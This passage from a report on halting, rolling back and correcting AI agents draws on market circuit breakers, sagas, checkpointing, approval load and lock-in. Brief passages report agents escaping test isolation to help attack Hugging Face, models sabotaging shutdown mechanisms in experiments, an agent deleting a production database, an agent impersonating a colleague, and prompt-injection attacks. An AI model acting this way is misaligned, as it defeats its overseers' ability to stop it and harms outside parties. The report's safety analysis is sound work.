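In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) argue that a regulator will underestimate how often a 5% limit would trip if the estimate is based on past prices from a market with no breaker, because nobody in such a market was selling to get out before a halt. The regulator may then set the limit too tight. But there is still a reason to have breakers, because in the model they make very large daily price swings less likely, even though they make medium ones more common.

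In the model, a halt lasts until the end of the day. Investors should be less afraid of being trapped when trading will resume in 15 minutes, unless they expect a longer halt to follow. Chen and colleagues report that market data support the prediction that prices become more volatile and trading surges near the limit. This evidence is hard to interpret because a market near its limit has just fallen a long way and would be volatile even without a breaker.

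In the model, circuit breakers can raise or lower investors' welfare, according to the working paper's abstract, which is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023). A halt blocks useful trades if people trade mainly to share risk, as when a nervous pensioner sells to somebody who can afford a loss, but it saves people from some of their own decisions if they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs. On the day of a crash, it is hard to tell which kind of trading dominates.

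### Four days in China

China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, after wild price swings the year before. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. After the 15-minute halt, it took seven minutes to fall from the first limit to the second. On 7 January it hit both limits again, and the session lasted half an hour, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day, after four days of trading.

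The gap between the limits probably made things worse, because once trading resumed, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. Something similar had happened in New York on 27 October 1997. After the Dow fell by 350 points, or about 4.5%, trading stopped for 30 minutes. It resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the loss had reached 550 points, which closed the market early. Prices steadied the next day. Regulators then replaced the fixed point limits with much wider percentage limits.

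Investors in China had other reasons to sell besides the circuit breaker. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Prices kept falling after the rule was removed, and the Shanghai market ended January about 23% down. The breaker may have sped up the falls on the two days it halted trading, but it can't explain the falls later that month.

### March 2020

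The US market-wide circuit breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic. The S&P 500 fell 7% within minutes of the opening on 9, 12 and 16 March, and again around lunchtime on 18 March. It ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%. Unlike the Chinese index, it never reached the next limit, which was six percentage points further away. Other countries halted trading too, and Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries that month.

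A working group of US exchanges and brokers concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rule, but the closing prices are at least consistent with their view. Hui Chen, the first author of the magnet-effect model, was less convinced, and asked in an interview with MIT Sloan whether it was necessary to stop the market so often when it was "going through a major fundamental shock". The Flash Crash ended within half an hour because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares fell. In March 2020 the bad news was real, and a 15-minute halt could only give people time to think.

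Halts may also interact with each other. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that had their own daily price ceilings. On one measure, the pull towards these ceilings grew six-fold when the market index came within 3% of its circuit breaker. The sample was small and other measures may show a weaker effect, but a designer who adds a halt should at least check how it affects existing ones.

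One proposed remedy is to trigger a halt when prices become too volatile instead of when they reach a certain level. In theory, this reduces the added volatility, probably because investors can see exactly how far the index is from a 7% fall, but with a volatility limit they have no particular price to sell ahead of. However, nobody can plan around a limit they can't see coming, and uncertainty about the rules helped keep buyers away on 6 May 2010.

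### What would trip a breaker for AI agents?

A stock exchange has three advantages that most groups of agents lack. It has a price that everyone accepts and that computers measure many times a second. All orders pass through a few central places, where an exchange can block them. And it has rules for cancelling some of the trades made before a halt.

*Distributional AGI Safety (2025)* proposes circuit breakers for whole economies of agents. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over a resource, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response would grow with the danger, from higher transaction charges or limits on the fastest agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. The agents could resume fully only after somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Market halts, by contrast, usually end after a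 set time, whether or not anybody knows what went wrong.

A trigger based on activity works only if the mistake creates extra activity. Suppose the pump company's agents normally take 1,000 actions an hour, and a breaker halts them when that number rises by half. In the growth model with b = 0.5, the catalogue error adds 50 actions an hour at first and reaches 500 an hour, enough to trip the breaker, after about 4.6 hours.

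| Breaker trips at | Time until halt | Affected actions | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% above normal | 2.8 hours | 400 | $22,000 |
| 50% above normal | 4.6 hours | 1,000 | $55,000 |
| No breaker, agents stopped by hand | 8 hours | 5,460 | $300,000 |

Either breaker would save most of the money, though the company would still have hundreds of actions to reverse. The tighter one would also trip on a busy Monday. But if the agents place their usual number of orders and get the diameter wrong, activity doesn't rise, so neither breaker trips. To catch that mistake, the company would have to check the content of orders, for example by tracking the share that suppliers query or customers return, and those figures arrive late.

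Circuit breakers are best suited to agents that trade in one marketplace. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to an insurer after a small price cut. The insurer responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest insurer, which then raises its price too. The marketplace can measure how many customers are switching and slow them down when the number jumps. Reid and colleagues also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade. The delay needs no trigger, so agents have no reason to rush to act before a limit is reached, but it slows down every transaction, including the good ones. If the delay halved b in the growth model, affected actions after eight hours would fall from 5,460 to 739.

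For breakers that protect a shared resource, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers secret so that agents can't game them. Secrecy might also weaken any magnet effect. An agent that knows it will lose access after 1,000 requests has a reason to make its requests early, like an investor who sells before a halt. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI agents do this. But secrecy also prevents honest companies from planning for a halt, because they don't know when one is close.

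### What a halt leaves half done

When an exchange halts trading, each share has either been sold or not, but an agent can stop halfway through a task. In OpenAI's example, an agent had invited only two of five people to a meeting when it stopped.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares halting AI agents with shutting down a chemical plant. Cutting the power to a reactor can cause the explosion the operator wanted to prevent, so trained staff close it down in a fixed order. A halted AI system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and somebody has to deal with each of them. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting power at once and winding down in a controlled way. A company might likewise block agents' new payments immediately but let a customer-service agent finish the message it is writing.

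Perez lists six places to halt a system of agents, usually under the control of different organisations.

| Where to halt | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Other programs carry out instructions it has already issued |
| The link to a tool or service | Company using the agent | The agent retries or finds another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The program starts again elsewhere |
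| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Records of what happened may be lost |

A halt at any of these places does not recall emails or payments already sent. Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervising agent pass the order to stop on to its sub-agents, and that every agent have a time limit in case the order never arrives.

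A halt far from the mistake can also stop a lot of useful work. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and didn't restore full access until 1 July. Customers whose agents relied on either model had to switch to another or wait.

An incident in July 2026 exposed the opposite problem, in which the people who notice the damage can't reach its source. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability found a way to message one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them helped break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

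### A halt that agents can't refuse

Unlike shares in a trading halt, agents may work around a circuit breaker. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These tests were artificial, and in a set of more realistic scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time.

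Agents can also stop too easily. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. If anyone can trigger a halt, rivals and vandals can easily interrupt a business.

Both problems are reasons to use halts that work whatever the model outputs. A model can only output a request to send an email. An ordinary program sends it, and the company can block that program by withdrawing its password. Anyone who withdraws the password should have to prove their identity.

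The law requires little of this so far. Perez found binding rules on stopping in only seven of 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and only three of those seven concern a system that is already running. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", but it doesn't define that state. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to cut off access to a model or shut it down, and would require them to preserve records. None of the 40 documents requires a halt at several places at once, which would be needed to stop a collective spread over several companies.

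Perez also used two language models to classify incidents in a public database of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop agents and physical machines, and mostly lacked the legal authority to stop harms such as deepfakes and fraud.

### Trading agents and their regulators

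AI agents that trade shares are an easier case than purchasing agents because they already work in markets with circuit breakers. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested whether those breakers would be enough. They gave three language models a shareholding and a fake news headline, and all three sold everything. The models did the same after reading the false press release that, in 2000, cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes.

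Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run because they all sold their whole holdings at nearly the same moment. The simulation included the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large companies' shares, but the pause never started in 300 runs. Even without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

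Two controls outside the model removed both effects. One froze orders without waiting for the model to respond, and the other set hard limits on losses. This is encouraging, but the market was simulated and simpler than a real one, and its agents were unusually alike. They also did nothing but trade, so freezing their orders left no half-finished tasks.

Circuit breakers appear to be rare in published designs. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none with a documented way to halt trading without consulting the language model. None of the seven that released their code enforced a loss limit outside the model. Commercial products may be safer, but they are spreading quickly. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026.

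Financial regulators have mostly issued warnings. In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and sell together under stress. By mid-2026, according to Wang and Saxena, the Bank was warning that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about trading agents, including whether they follow one another. The International Monetary Fund went a little further in 2024, advising regulators and exchanges to consider whether AI-driven trading calls for new circuit breakers.

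Since 2018 the EU has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which cancels all their outstanding orders at once, whether a language model or an older program placed them. Like the five-second pause in 2010, this cancellation leaves completed trades in place.

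## How far can agents' actions be made reversible in advance?

Correcting what agents did before a halt often depends on precautions someone took earlier, such as saving a copy of a file or choosing a supplier that accepts returns. These precautions cost money and can slow the agents down, so a company needs some idea of how much they help.

### What is reversibility worth?

Economists first worked out the value of keeping a choice reversible by studying land use. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a tract of land that its owner could either preserve or permanently develop, without yet knowing how valuable either use would be. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, after learning more, while an owner who develops it now can't go back. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) analysed a similar choice about a ring road around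 Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the permanent option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

Suppose one of the pump company's agents can sign a contract that gains €100 with probability 0.8 and loses €300 otherwise. Waiting a day would cost €5 and reveal which outcome the contract would bring.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
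|---|---|---|
| Sign now, with no way to cancel | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | €20 |
| Wait, and sign only if the contract is good | 0.8 × 100 − 5 | €75 |
| Sign now, and cancel for €20 if it is bad | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 | €76 |

Somebody who looked only at averages would sign now, since €20 is better than nothing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the 1974 model and gives the value of keeping the choice open as

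E[max(act, don't act)] − max(E[act], E[don't act])

where E is the average over everything that might happen. In the example, the first part is €80, because a company that knows the outcome signs only good contracts. The second part is €20. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth €60, or €55 after paying for the delay. Before that payment the value can't be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore it and choose as before. It is zero if the wait teaches them nothing that would change their choice.

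Being able to cancel is worth €56 to a company that must sign today or never. To a company that could have waited, it is worth €1. Even that €1 depends on the company noticing the problem and cancelling before the loss falls. If cancellation works only with probability q, and a failed attempt costs nothing beyond the €300, signing now is worth

20 + 56q

Acting immediately and cancelling if necessary is better than waiting, which costs €5, only if cancellation works more than 98% of the time. If waiting cost €30, cancellation would have to work only 54% of the time. An undo function is therefore most valuable for urgent actions, and for others a short wait will often do just as well. When waiting costs €5, it is also the better choice once the price of cancelling passes €25, which can happen in an afternoon if other agents build on the contract.

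Waiting can lose more money than it saves. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $100 this year, and from next year they will sell for either $150 or $50 forever, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building the factory now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. But if the factory cost less than about $642, building it now would be better, because the company would lose more from a year without sales than it would save by avoiding a bad investment. By the same logic, an agent shouldn't wait a day before buying a €3 washer.

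Pindyck's factory has no resale value. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, let the firm sell its equipment later, and treat this as an option that the firm acquires along with the equipment. The option makes the firm more willing to invest. It also loses value as the equipment becomes obsolete and its resale price falls, much as the right to return 200 seals loses value while the supplier's return period runs out. (Fisher argues that the option in the land problem and the option to postpone an investment are the same thing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats them as two concepts.)

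### Planning the compensation first

Programmers can decide how to compensate for a step before they take it. Garcia-Molina and Salem designed a method for this in *Sagas* (1987), for databases where one long job could tie up records and keep shorter jobs waiting. They split the long job into a sequence of small transactions and let other jobs run between them. If the sequence, called a saga, can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions for the steps it has already completed.

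The pump company could set up its seal order as a saga.

| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| Order the seals | Cancel the order |
| Book the truck | Cancel the booking |
| Email the customers | Send a correction |

If the haulier has no truck, the system cancels the order and never sends the emails. It leaves the emails until last because a correction doesn't fully undo an email that has already been sent.

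A saga trades some protection for speed. Each step takes effect as soon as it is complete, so outsiders can act on it before the saga ends. The supplier might cut the rubber while the agent is still looking for a truck. A compensating step can also fail, for instance if the supplier refuses the cancellation, and then a person at the company has to take over.

The bigger limitation is that a saga starts compensating when a step fails, and ordering the wrong seals doesn't register as a failure. The supplier confirms the order, the haulier confirms the truck, and the saga finishes normally. The list of compensating steps is still useful once an employee notices that the diameter is wrong, but it doesn't shorten the detection delay.

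Chang and Geng's SagaLLM (2025) applies this kind of compensation to plans that several language-model agents carry out together, and keeps a lasting record of their context. Compensation is harder for agents than for databases because agents often choose their steps as they work. A programmer who writes a saga knows every step in advance and can pair each with a compensating step. If an agent decides halfway through to ring the haulier's competitor, no compensating step will have been written for that call.

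### Returning to a saved state

An agent that works mostly on files can use saved copies instead. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that saves an agent's conversation and working files each time the underlying model makes a decision. If the agent concludes it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point, writes a note about what it has learned, and restarts from there with the note in its conversation.

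The program was tested on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a checking program reported the first requirement the work had failed. Agents running GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when they could only continue from where they were, and 87.8% when they could go back.

In one task, a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair astronomy software and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with working ones. When the agent could only carry on, it made new damaged files that didn't match the originals. When it had to restart after each failure, it got the files back but lost its finished repairs, and it never met all the requirements in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before it ran the program, kept the repairs and completed the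 task.

Restoring only part of the saved state worked much less well.

| What the agent got back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files, conversation and note | 87.8% |
| Files and note, but not the earlier conversation | 65.9% |
| Nothing (it carried on) | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation, but no note | 51.2% |
| Conversation and note, but not the earlier files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial restores did worse than no restore. An agent that gets back its old conversation but not its old files is working from a false description of its workspace, the same mismatch that Wu and colleagues found across five agent systems. Without the note, an agent can repeat a bad decision because it no longer has any record of having made it.

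The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established set of command-line tasks. Agents completed 78.7% by carrying on, 83.1% by using AgentRewind and 70.8% by restarting. The advantage also depends on the agent finding out about its mistake. Zhuang and colleagues gave every agent a checking program that reported each failure immediately, but a purchasing agent has no such program. If nobody tells it that the seals are the wrong size, it has no reason to go back.

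AgentRewind restores only the agent's working folder. It can't undo network requests or anything that an outside service has done in response.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Restoring an agent to a state saved just before its error would have been enough to rescue 35 of the runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A note like AgentRewind's might have rescued some of these 56, provided that somebody had recognised the plan as the problem.

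Half of the errors arose within the first 18% of the run, and an error typically took about two-thirds of the run to have a visible effect. In 72% of the failed runs, the agents' own records contained evidence against the error before the task failed, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those runs. An agent or a tool flagged some problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses removed the error. These figures are approximate because a language model, Claude, classified the runs, with one copy reading each.

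Wang and colleagues also describe an error that restoring the agent to an earlier state could not have repaired. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent would have left the account with the wrong name.

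Agents that keep memories for weeks have more to restore. *Always-On Agents*, the June 2026 survey that found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, calls it "the rarest capability" in the life of an agent's memory. The survey's definition of recoverability includes rolling back a bad record, whatever the agent derived from it, and the decisions it affected. If the purchasing agent has wrongly stored "pump 7 takes 40 mm seals", deleting that line is easy, but the agent may also have used it to write a summary of standard parts, learn a reordering routine, and place four orders. The survey also discusses rollback as a possible target for attackers, so a company has to control who can use it.

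### Holding actions back and recording them

Gmail's "undo send" feature holds an email for up to 30 seconds before sending it, so that the user can still cancel it. A company can hold its agents' outward actions in the same way. The agents could prepare an order, a booking and some emails, and the company would release all three only after a check.

The check can then cover the whole plan. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that ordinary access controls decide on one request at a time, although a series of permitted steps can add up to something that nobody authorised. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to email a customer, but not to email the customer after reading the file. Tallam's design checks a plan before any of it takes effect, and can approve, refuse, narrow or postpone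 it. In tests of the part that makes these decisions, each decision took a few millionths of a second. Nobody has yet tested the full design with working agents.

Many plans can't wait this way. The agent may need the supplier's answer before it can choose a truck, and the supplier can't answer an email that the system is holding. The company can release the question and hold the order, but sending a question is also an action that outsiders may respond to. A plan can also follow every permission rule and still contain the wrong diameter, so the pump company would need a separate check that compares the order with the parts drawing.

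When an agent's action does affect something outside the system, a company can keep a record of it that survives when the agent is restored to an earlier state. Zheng and colleagues, whose restored agents paid twice, propose ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what an agent can retry after a restore. The record must be stored outside the part of the system that gets restored, or restoring the agent will erase the record of the payment too.

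Matching a new request to an old one takes judgment, because a restored agent may word the same request differently. Blocking only exact copies will let some repeated payments through, but blocking everything similar may stop a second order that the company wants. Asking a person about near matches is reasonable when they are rare.

AgentRewind takes the results of earlier steps from a log instead of repeating them, so an email that the agent sent before the chosen point won't go out twice. Emails the agent sent after that point can still be duplicated unless its note or a separate record mentions them. Even a perfect record can only prevent a duplicate payment and can't reverse the original.

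### Which tools can an agent undo?

All of these methods require somebody to know which actions need them. Waghmare and Sufi tried to provide this information by labelling the 536 tools described earlier, which came from 20 servers. They used five levels, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Level | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action has no effect | Act | 333 |
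| R1 | Restoring the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify somebody | 31 |
| R2 | Compensation at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4 | Nothing works | Never act without permission | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are at the most irreversible level and 15% are at R1. The share of agents' actions that are irreversible may differ, because agents use some tools far more than others.

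The labels are uncertain. Sufi's review matched the draft on only 75 of 148 labels. It covered all 31 tools that the draft had placed at R1, but put only two tools at that level.

The review shows that a company shouldn't let an agent act freely just because a tool's effects are labeled reversible. It doesn't show that half the draft labels are wrong, despite the match rate of 51%, because Sufi, one of the study's two authors, worked from an AI system's suggestions and approved 139 of the 148 ratings in batches. At least one suggestion was mistaken. It classed a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool has an option that writes a file.

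Some tools may not fit a single label. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. When the page itself saved a copy after every change, the plain text came back in all three browsers. Closing a tab can therefore be harmless or irreversible for an agent, depending on how somebody else built the page.

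Even an undo that works exactly as described can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi found that undoing a change to a database, like restoring a file, could erase a later writer's work. An agent created a table, another writer added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to its original state but also erased the row. A test that only compared the database before the agent's action and after the undo would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

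The researchers tried a safeguard that allows an undo only if nobody has changed anything since the agent acted. It saved the later work every time but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. A narrower undo did better. When an agent had changed one row of a table, a command could restore that row's old value without touching changes to other rows. If somebody had since changed the same row, the command did nothing.

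A backup is more useful if it records each change separately. If a company has only a nightly copy of its entire parts catalogue, restoring that copy to fix one wrong diameter also erases the day's other edits. With a record of each change, an employee can correct just that entry, though the orders that agents placed using it are still outstanding.

### How much approval can people give?

The obvious safeguard for an action that nobody can undo is to ask a person first. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often agents would need to ask by applying several rules to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. In 949 runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in material that the agent read. The other 1,209 were harmless.

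The attack succeeded in 47 runs. In 29 of these, the researchers could identify the harmful action, and they checked which rules would have paused it.

| When the system asks a person | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Requests in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that writes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| When Waghmare and Sufi's guard requires it | 29 | 1,904 |

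Once an agent has read data in a session, their guard treats any action that could send data to an outsider as irreversible, unless the recipient is on an approved list. The guard caught 11 more harmful actions than the simpler rule and needed only nine more requests.

The guard's perfect score depends on treating a web page fetch as an action that can send information out, not just as reading. When the researchers counted fetches as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 of 29, the same as the simpler rule. The score also leaves out the 18 successful attacks that they couldn't trace to a single action. And since all 29 cases were attacks, the score is weak evidence of how the guard would handle honest mistakes. It would probably pause an order for seals, but it can't tell whether the seals are the right size.

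The guard added few requests, but the number was already high. With the guard, there would have been an average of 1.6 requests per harmless run, and 85% of the runs that originally succeeded would have been interrupted at least once. If the pump company's agents did 1,000 such tasks a day, someone would have to answer about 1,575 requests, which would take about 13 hours at 30 seconds each.

People under this kind of pressure stop reading carefully. In a 2006 review of studies of prescribing software, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so the doctors were often right to override them. But a doctor who has dismissed forty useless warnings may also dismiss one that matters. Suppose one in 200 of the pump company's requests contains a mistake, which makes about eight mistakes a day.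 A careful reviewer who catches 90% of them would miss about one a day. A tired reviewer who catches 20% would miss about six, and the reviews would still delay the company's work.

Backups could in principle reduce the burden of asking permission, since an agent doesn't need permission for an action it can exactly undo. They made almost no difference in the replay. Only 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for a private backup, and 14 of those 15 were in the attacked runs. In the harmless runs, backups reduced the number of requests from 1,904 to 1,903.

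An agreed budget looks more promising. A company might let its agents place up to €500 of cancellable orders a day without asking, and require them to ask only about larger or permanent commitments. The replay had no such budget, so it may overstate how many requests a company with one would receive. The budget should apply to all the agents together, because otherwise a hundred of them could each spend €500 on the same wrong seal.

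Using a second AI model as the reviewer saves human effort but can stop agents from finishing their work. Zhuang and colleagues had a safety model review each action and reject any it classified as unsafe. With GPT-5.4, agents did markedly worse under review than when they carried on without it, and with GPT-5.4 mini they did about the same. The model was screening for dangerous actions, so these results don't rule out a reviewer that checks for mistakes, but they do suggest that a company should measure how much useful work a reviewer blocks before using it to review every action.

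### Taking more risks because undo exists

An agent that can cancel a bad contract should be willing to sign riskier ones. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before and the agent can't wait. A permanent contract is then worth signing only if it has more than a 75% chance of being good, but if the company can cancel for €20, a 17% chance is enough. Dixit and Pindyck would consider this sensible, because the company is using a valuable option it owns.

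Taking a risk because an action can be undone is sensible only if it really can be undone. A contract with a 50% chance of being good is worth €40 if the company can cancel it and loses €100 on average if it can't. Agents sometimes misjudge what they can undo. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test system.

More risk-taking also means more to reverse. Suppose agents consider 1,000 contracts whose chances of being good are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

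| | No cancellation | Cancellation for €20 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | 250 | 833 |
| Bad contracts | 31 | 347 |
| Expected gain | €12,500 | €41,700 |

The company earns more than three times as much with cancellation, so it would be foolish to refuse the option just because it leads to more mistakes. But the company now depends on 347 cancellations going through. If the supplier's staff can process only 100 before the losses occur, the other 247 bad contracts cost €300 each instead of €20, and the expected gain of €41,700 becomes a loss of about €27,500.

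Agents that share a model or a parts catalogue are likely to need to reverse the same action at the same time. One repair firm can return 200 bad seals to a supplier that will sell them to somebody else. If a hundred firms discover the same fault in the same week, the supplier has 20,000 seals to take back and no one to sell them to. A test of one cancellation wouldn't reveal this problem. Dixit and Pindyck mention a similar difficulty with steel plants. A steelmaker wants to sell its plant when the steel market is weak, which is when no other steelmaker wants to buy one.

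## Could correcting AI agents come to cost more than leaving them running?

If a supplier can't take back 20,000 bad seals, the repair firms must scrap them or fit them anyway. Fitting them can be sensible. A seal that leaks slightly in a pump due for replacement next year may do less harm than taking the pump apart. The same reasoning applies to agents that keep doing harm. Correcting them stops being worthwhile when

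reversal cost + lost service > harm still to come

Lost service is the useful work that goes undone while the agents are off. It is strictly part of reversal cost, but listing it separately helps because it depends on how long the halt lasts. The formula leaves out harm already done and future harm that correction wouldn't prevent.

### When correction stops paying for itself

Suppose a city's AI agents plan repairs to its water pipes, and a flaw in how they rank the pipes causes €1 million of avoidable bursts a month. A replacement system is due in month 24. Going back to the old plans would cost €2 million at first, but that cost doubles every six months as other agents base budgets, roadworks and contracts on the flawed plans. City engineers can do the planning until the replacement arrives, so stopping the agents would not interrupt service.

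| Month of correction | Harm still to come | Reversal cost | Total, including harm already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €24 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| 6 | €18 million | €4 million | €10 million |
| 12 | €12 million | €8 million | €20 million |
| 14 | €10 million | €10.1 million | €24.1 million |
| 18 | €6 million | €16 million | €34 million |

Doing nothing costs €24 million, and the cost of correction reaches that amount at about month 14. The city has reason to decide sooner, because correcting in month 12, while still cheaper than doing nothing, costs ten times as much as correcting on the first day.

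The break-even month depends heavily on the assumptions.

| What changes | Break-even month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 |
| The city ignores half the damage because it falls on householders | 10 to 11 |
| Managing without the agents costs €300,000 a month | 12 |
| The reversal cost stops rising at €8 million | 16 |
| The monthly damage doubles every year | 19 |
| No replacement is coming | 34, if the city discounts future losses by 1% a month |

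Without an end date or a discount, the total future harm is unlimited, so correction always looks worthwhile. With the discount, the total is €100 million. A city that could raise only €50 million would be unable to pay for correction from about month 28, six months before correction stopped being worthwhile. Harmful agents can therefore keep running even when everyone agrees they should be corrected, because nobody can afford to do it.

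These sums also cover only two options, correcting everything or correcting nothing. The city could instead take new planning away from the agents and let the existing contracts run out. If this cost €2 million in month 14 and prevented 60% of the remaining damage, the city would avoid €6 million in damage. Stopping agents may therefore cost little even when their past work is too expensive to reverse.

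### Lock-in on the scale of a country

Fossil fuel use is the best-studied case of a society struggling to change course. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that industrial countries have become locked into these fuels because their equipment and institutions developed together. Cars, for example, need roads, filling stations and traffic lights, which are run by public bodies or companies and by workers with the necessary skills.

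In 1885 people considered the petrol engine the least promising way to power a vehicle because it was noisy, dirty and dangerous. But petrol was a cheap by-product of making kerosene, and the carmaker Olds switched to petrol because of an 1895 race. Mass production then made petrol cars cheaper and better, much as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. Unruh adds that governments and professions grow up around the winning technology and protect it, sometimes with subsidies.

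Economists have disputed whether lock-in explains why cleaner equipment spreads slowly. One objection is that firms would already have bought the equipment if it saved money, so engineers may be overlooking some of its costs. Unruh points to a 1980 British government study that found cost-effective ways to cut the energy used per unit of output by 20%. After Britain had made those savings, a 1990 study found ways to save another 20%. This suggests that at least some of the savings were real. Unruh's overall argument, however, is a narrative without a formal model.

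Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the power stations, factories, vehicles and other equipment then in use would emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if their owners ran them as usual until they wore out. The range was 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending mainly on how long and how hard the equipment runs. Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) estimates that the world can emit only another 170 billion tonnes if it is to limit warming to 1.5°C. Fossil fuels have released roughly 300 billion tonnes since 2018, and subtracting that from the central estimate leaves about twice the remaining budget.

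Climate scientists call these "committed emissions", but owners could avoid them by retiring the equipment early and giving up its future earnings. The 658 billion tonnes therefore measure future harm, not the cost of reversal. Nobody seems to have produced a similar estimate for AI agents.

Unruh describes carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent, and Unruh (2002) suggested that escaping it may require pressure from outside the energy system. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024, helped by a carbon price and limits on air pollution.

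AI equipment should be easier to abandon than a power station. Cloud companies usually write off their servers over about five or six years, while a coal plant can run for forty. A city that wants to stop using agents will often have a convenient time to do it, when its hardware is due for replacement or its contract ends.

Lost skills may be a bigger obstacle. In the water example, the engineers who could have taken over in month 1 may have left or be out of practice by month 14, so the lost service is no longer zero. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they started using an AI aid, and in 22.4% of those done without the aid afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the centres might explain some of the fall. But if doctors can lose that much skill within months, a city that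 has used agents for ten years may have nobody left who can plan repairs.

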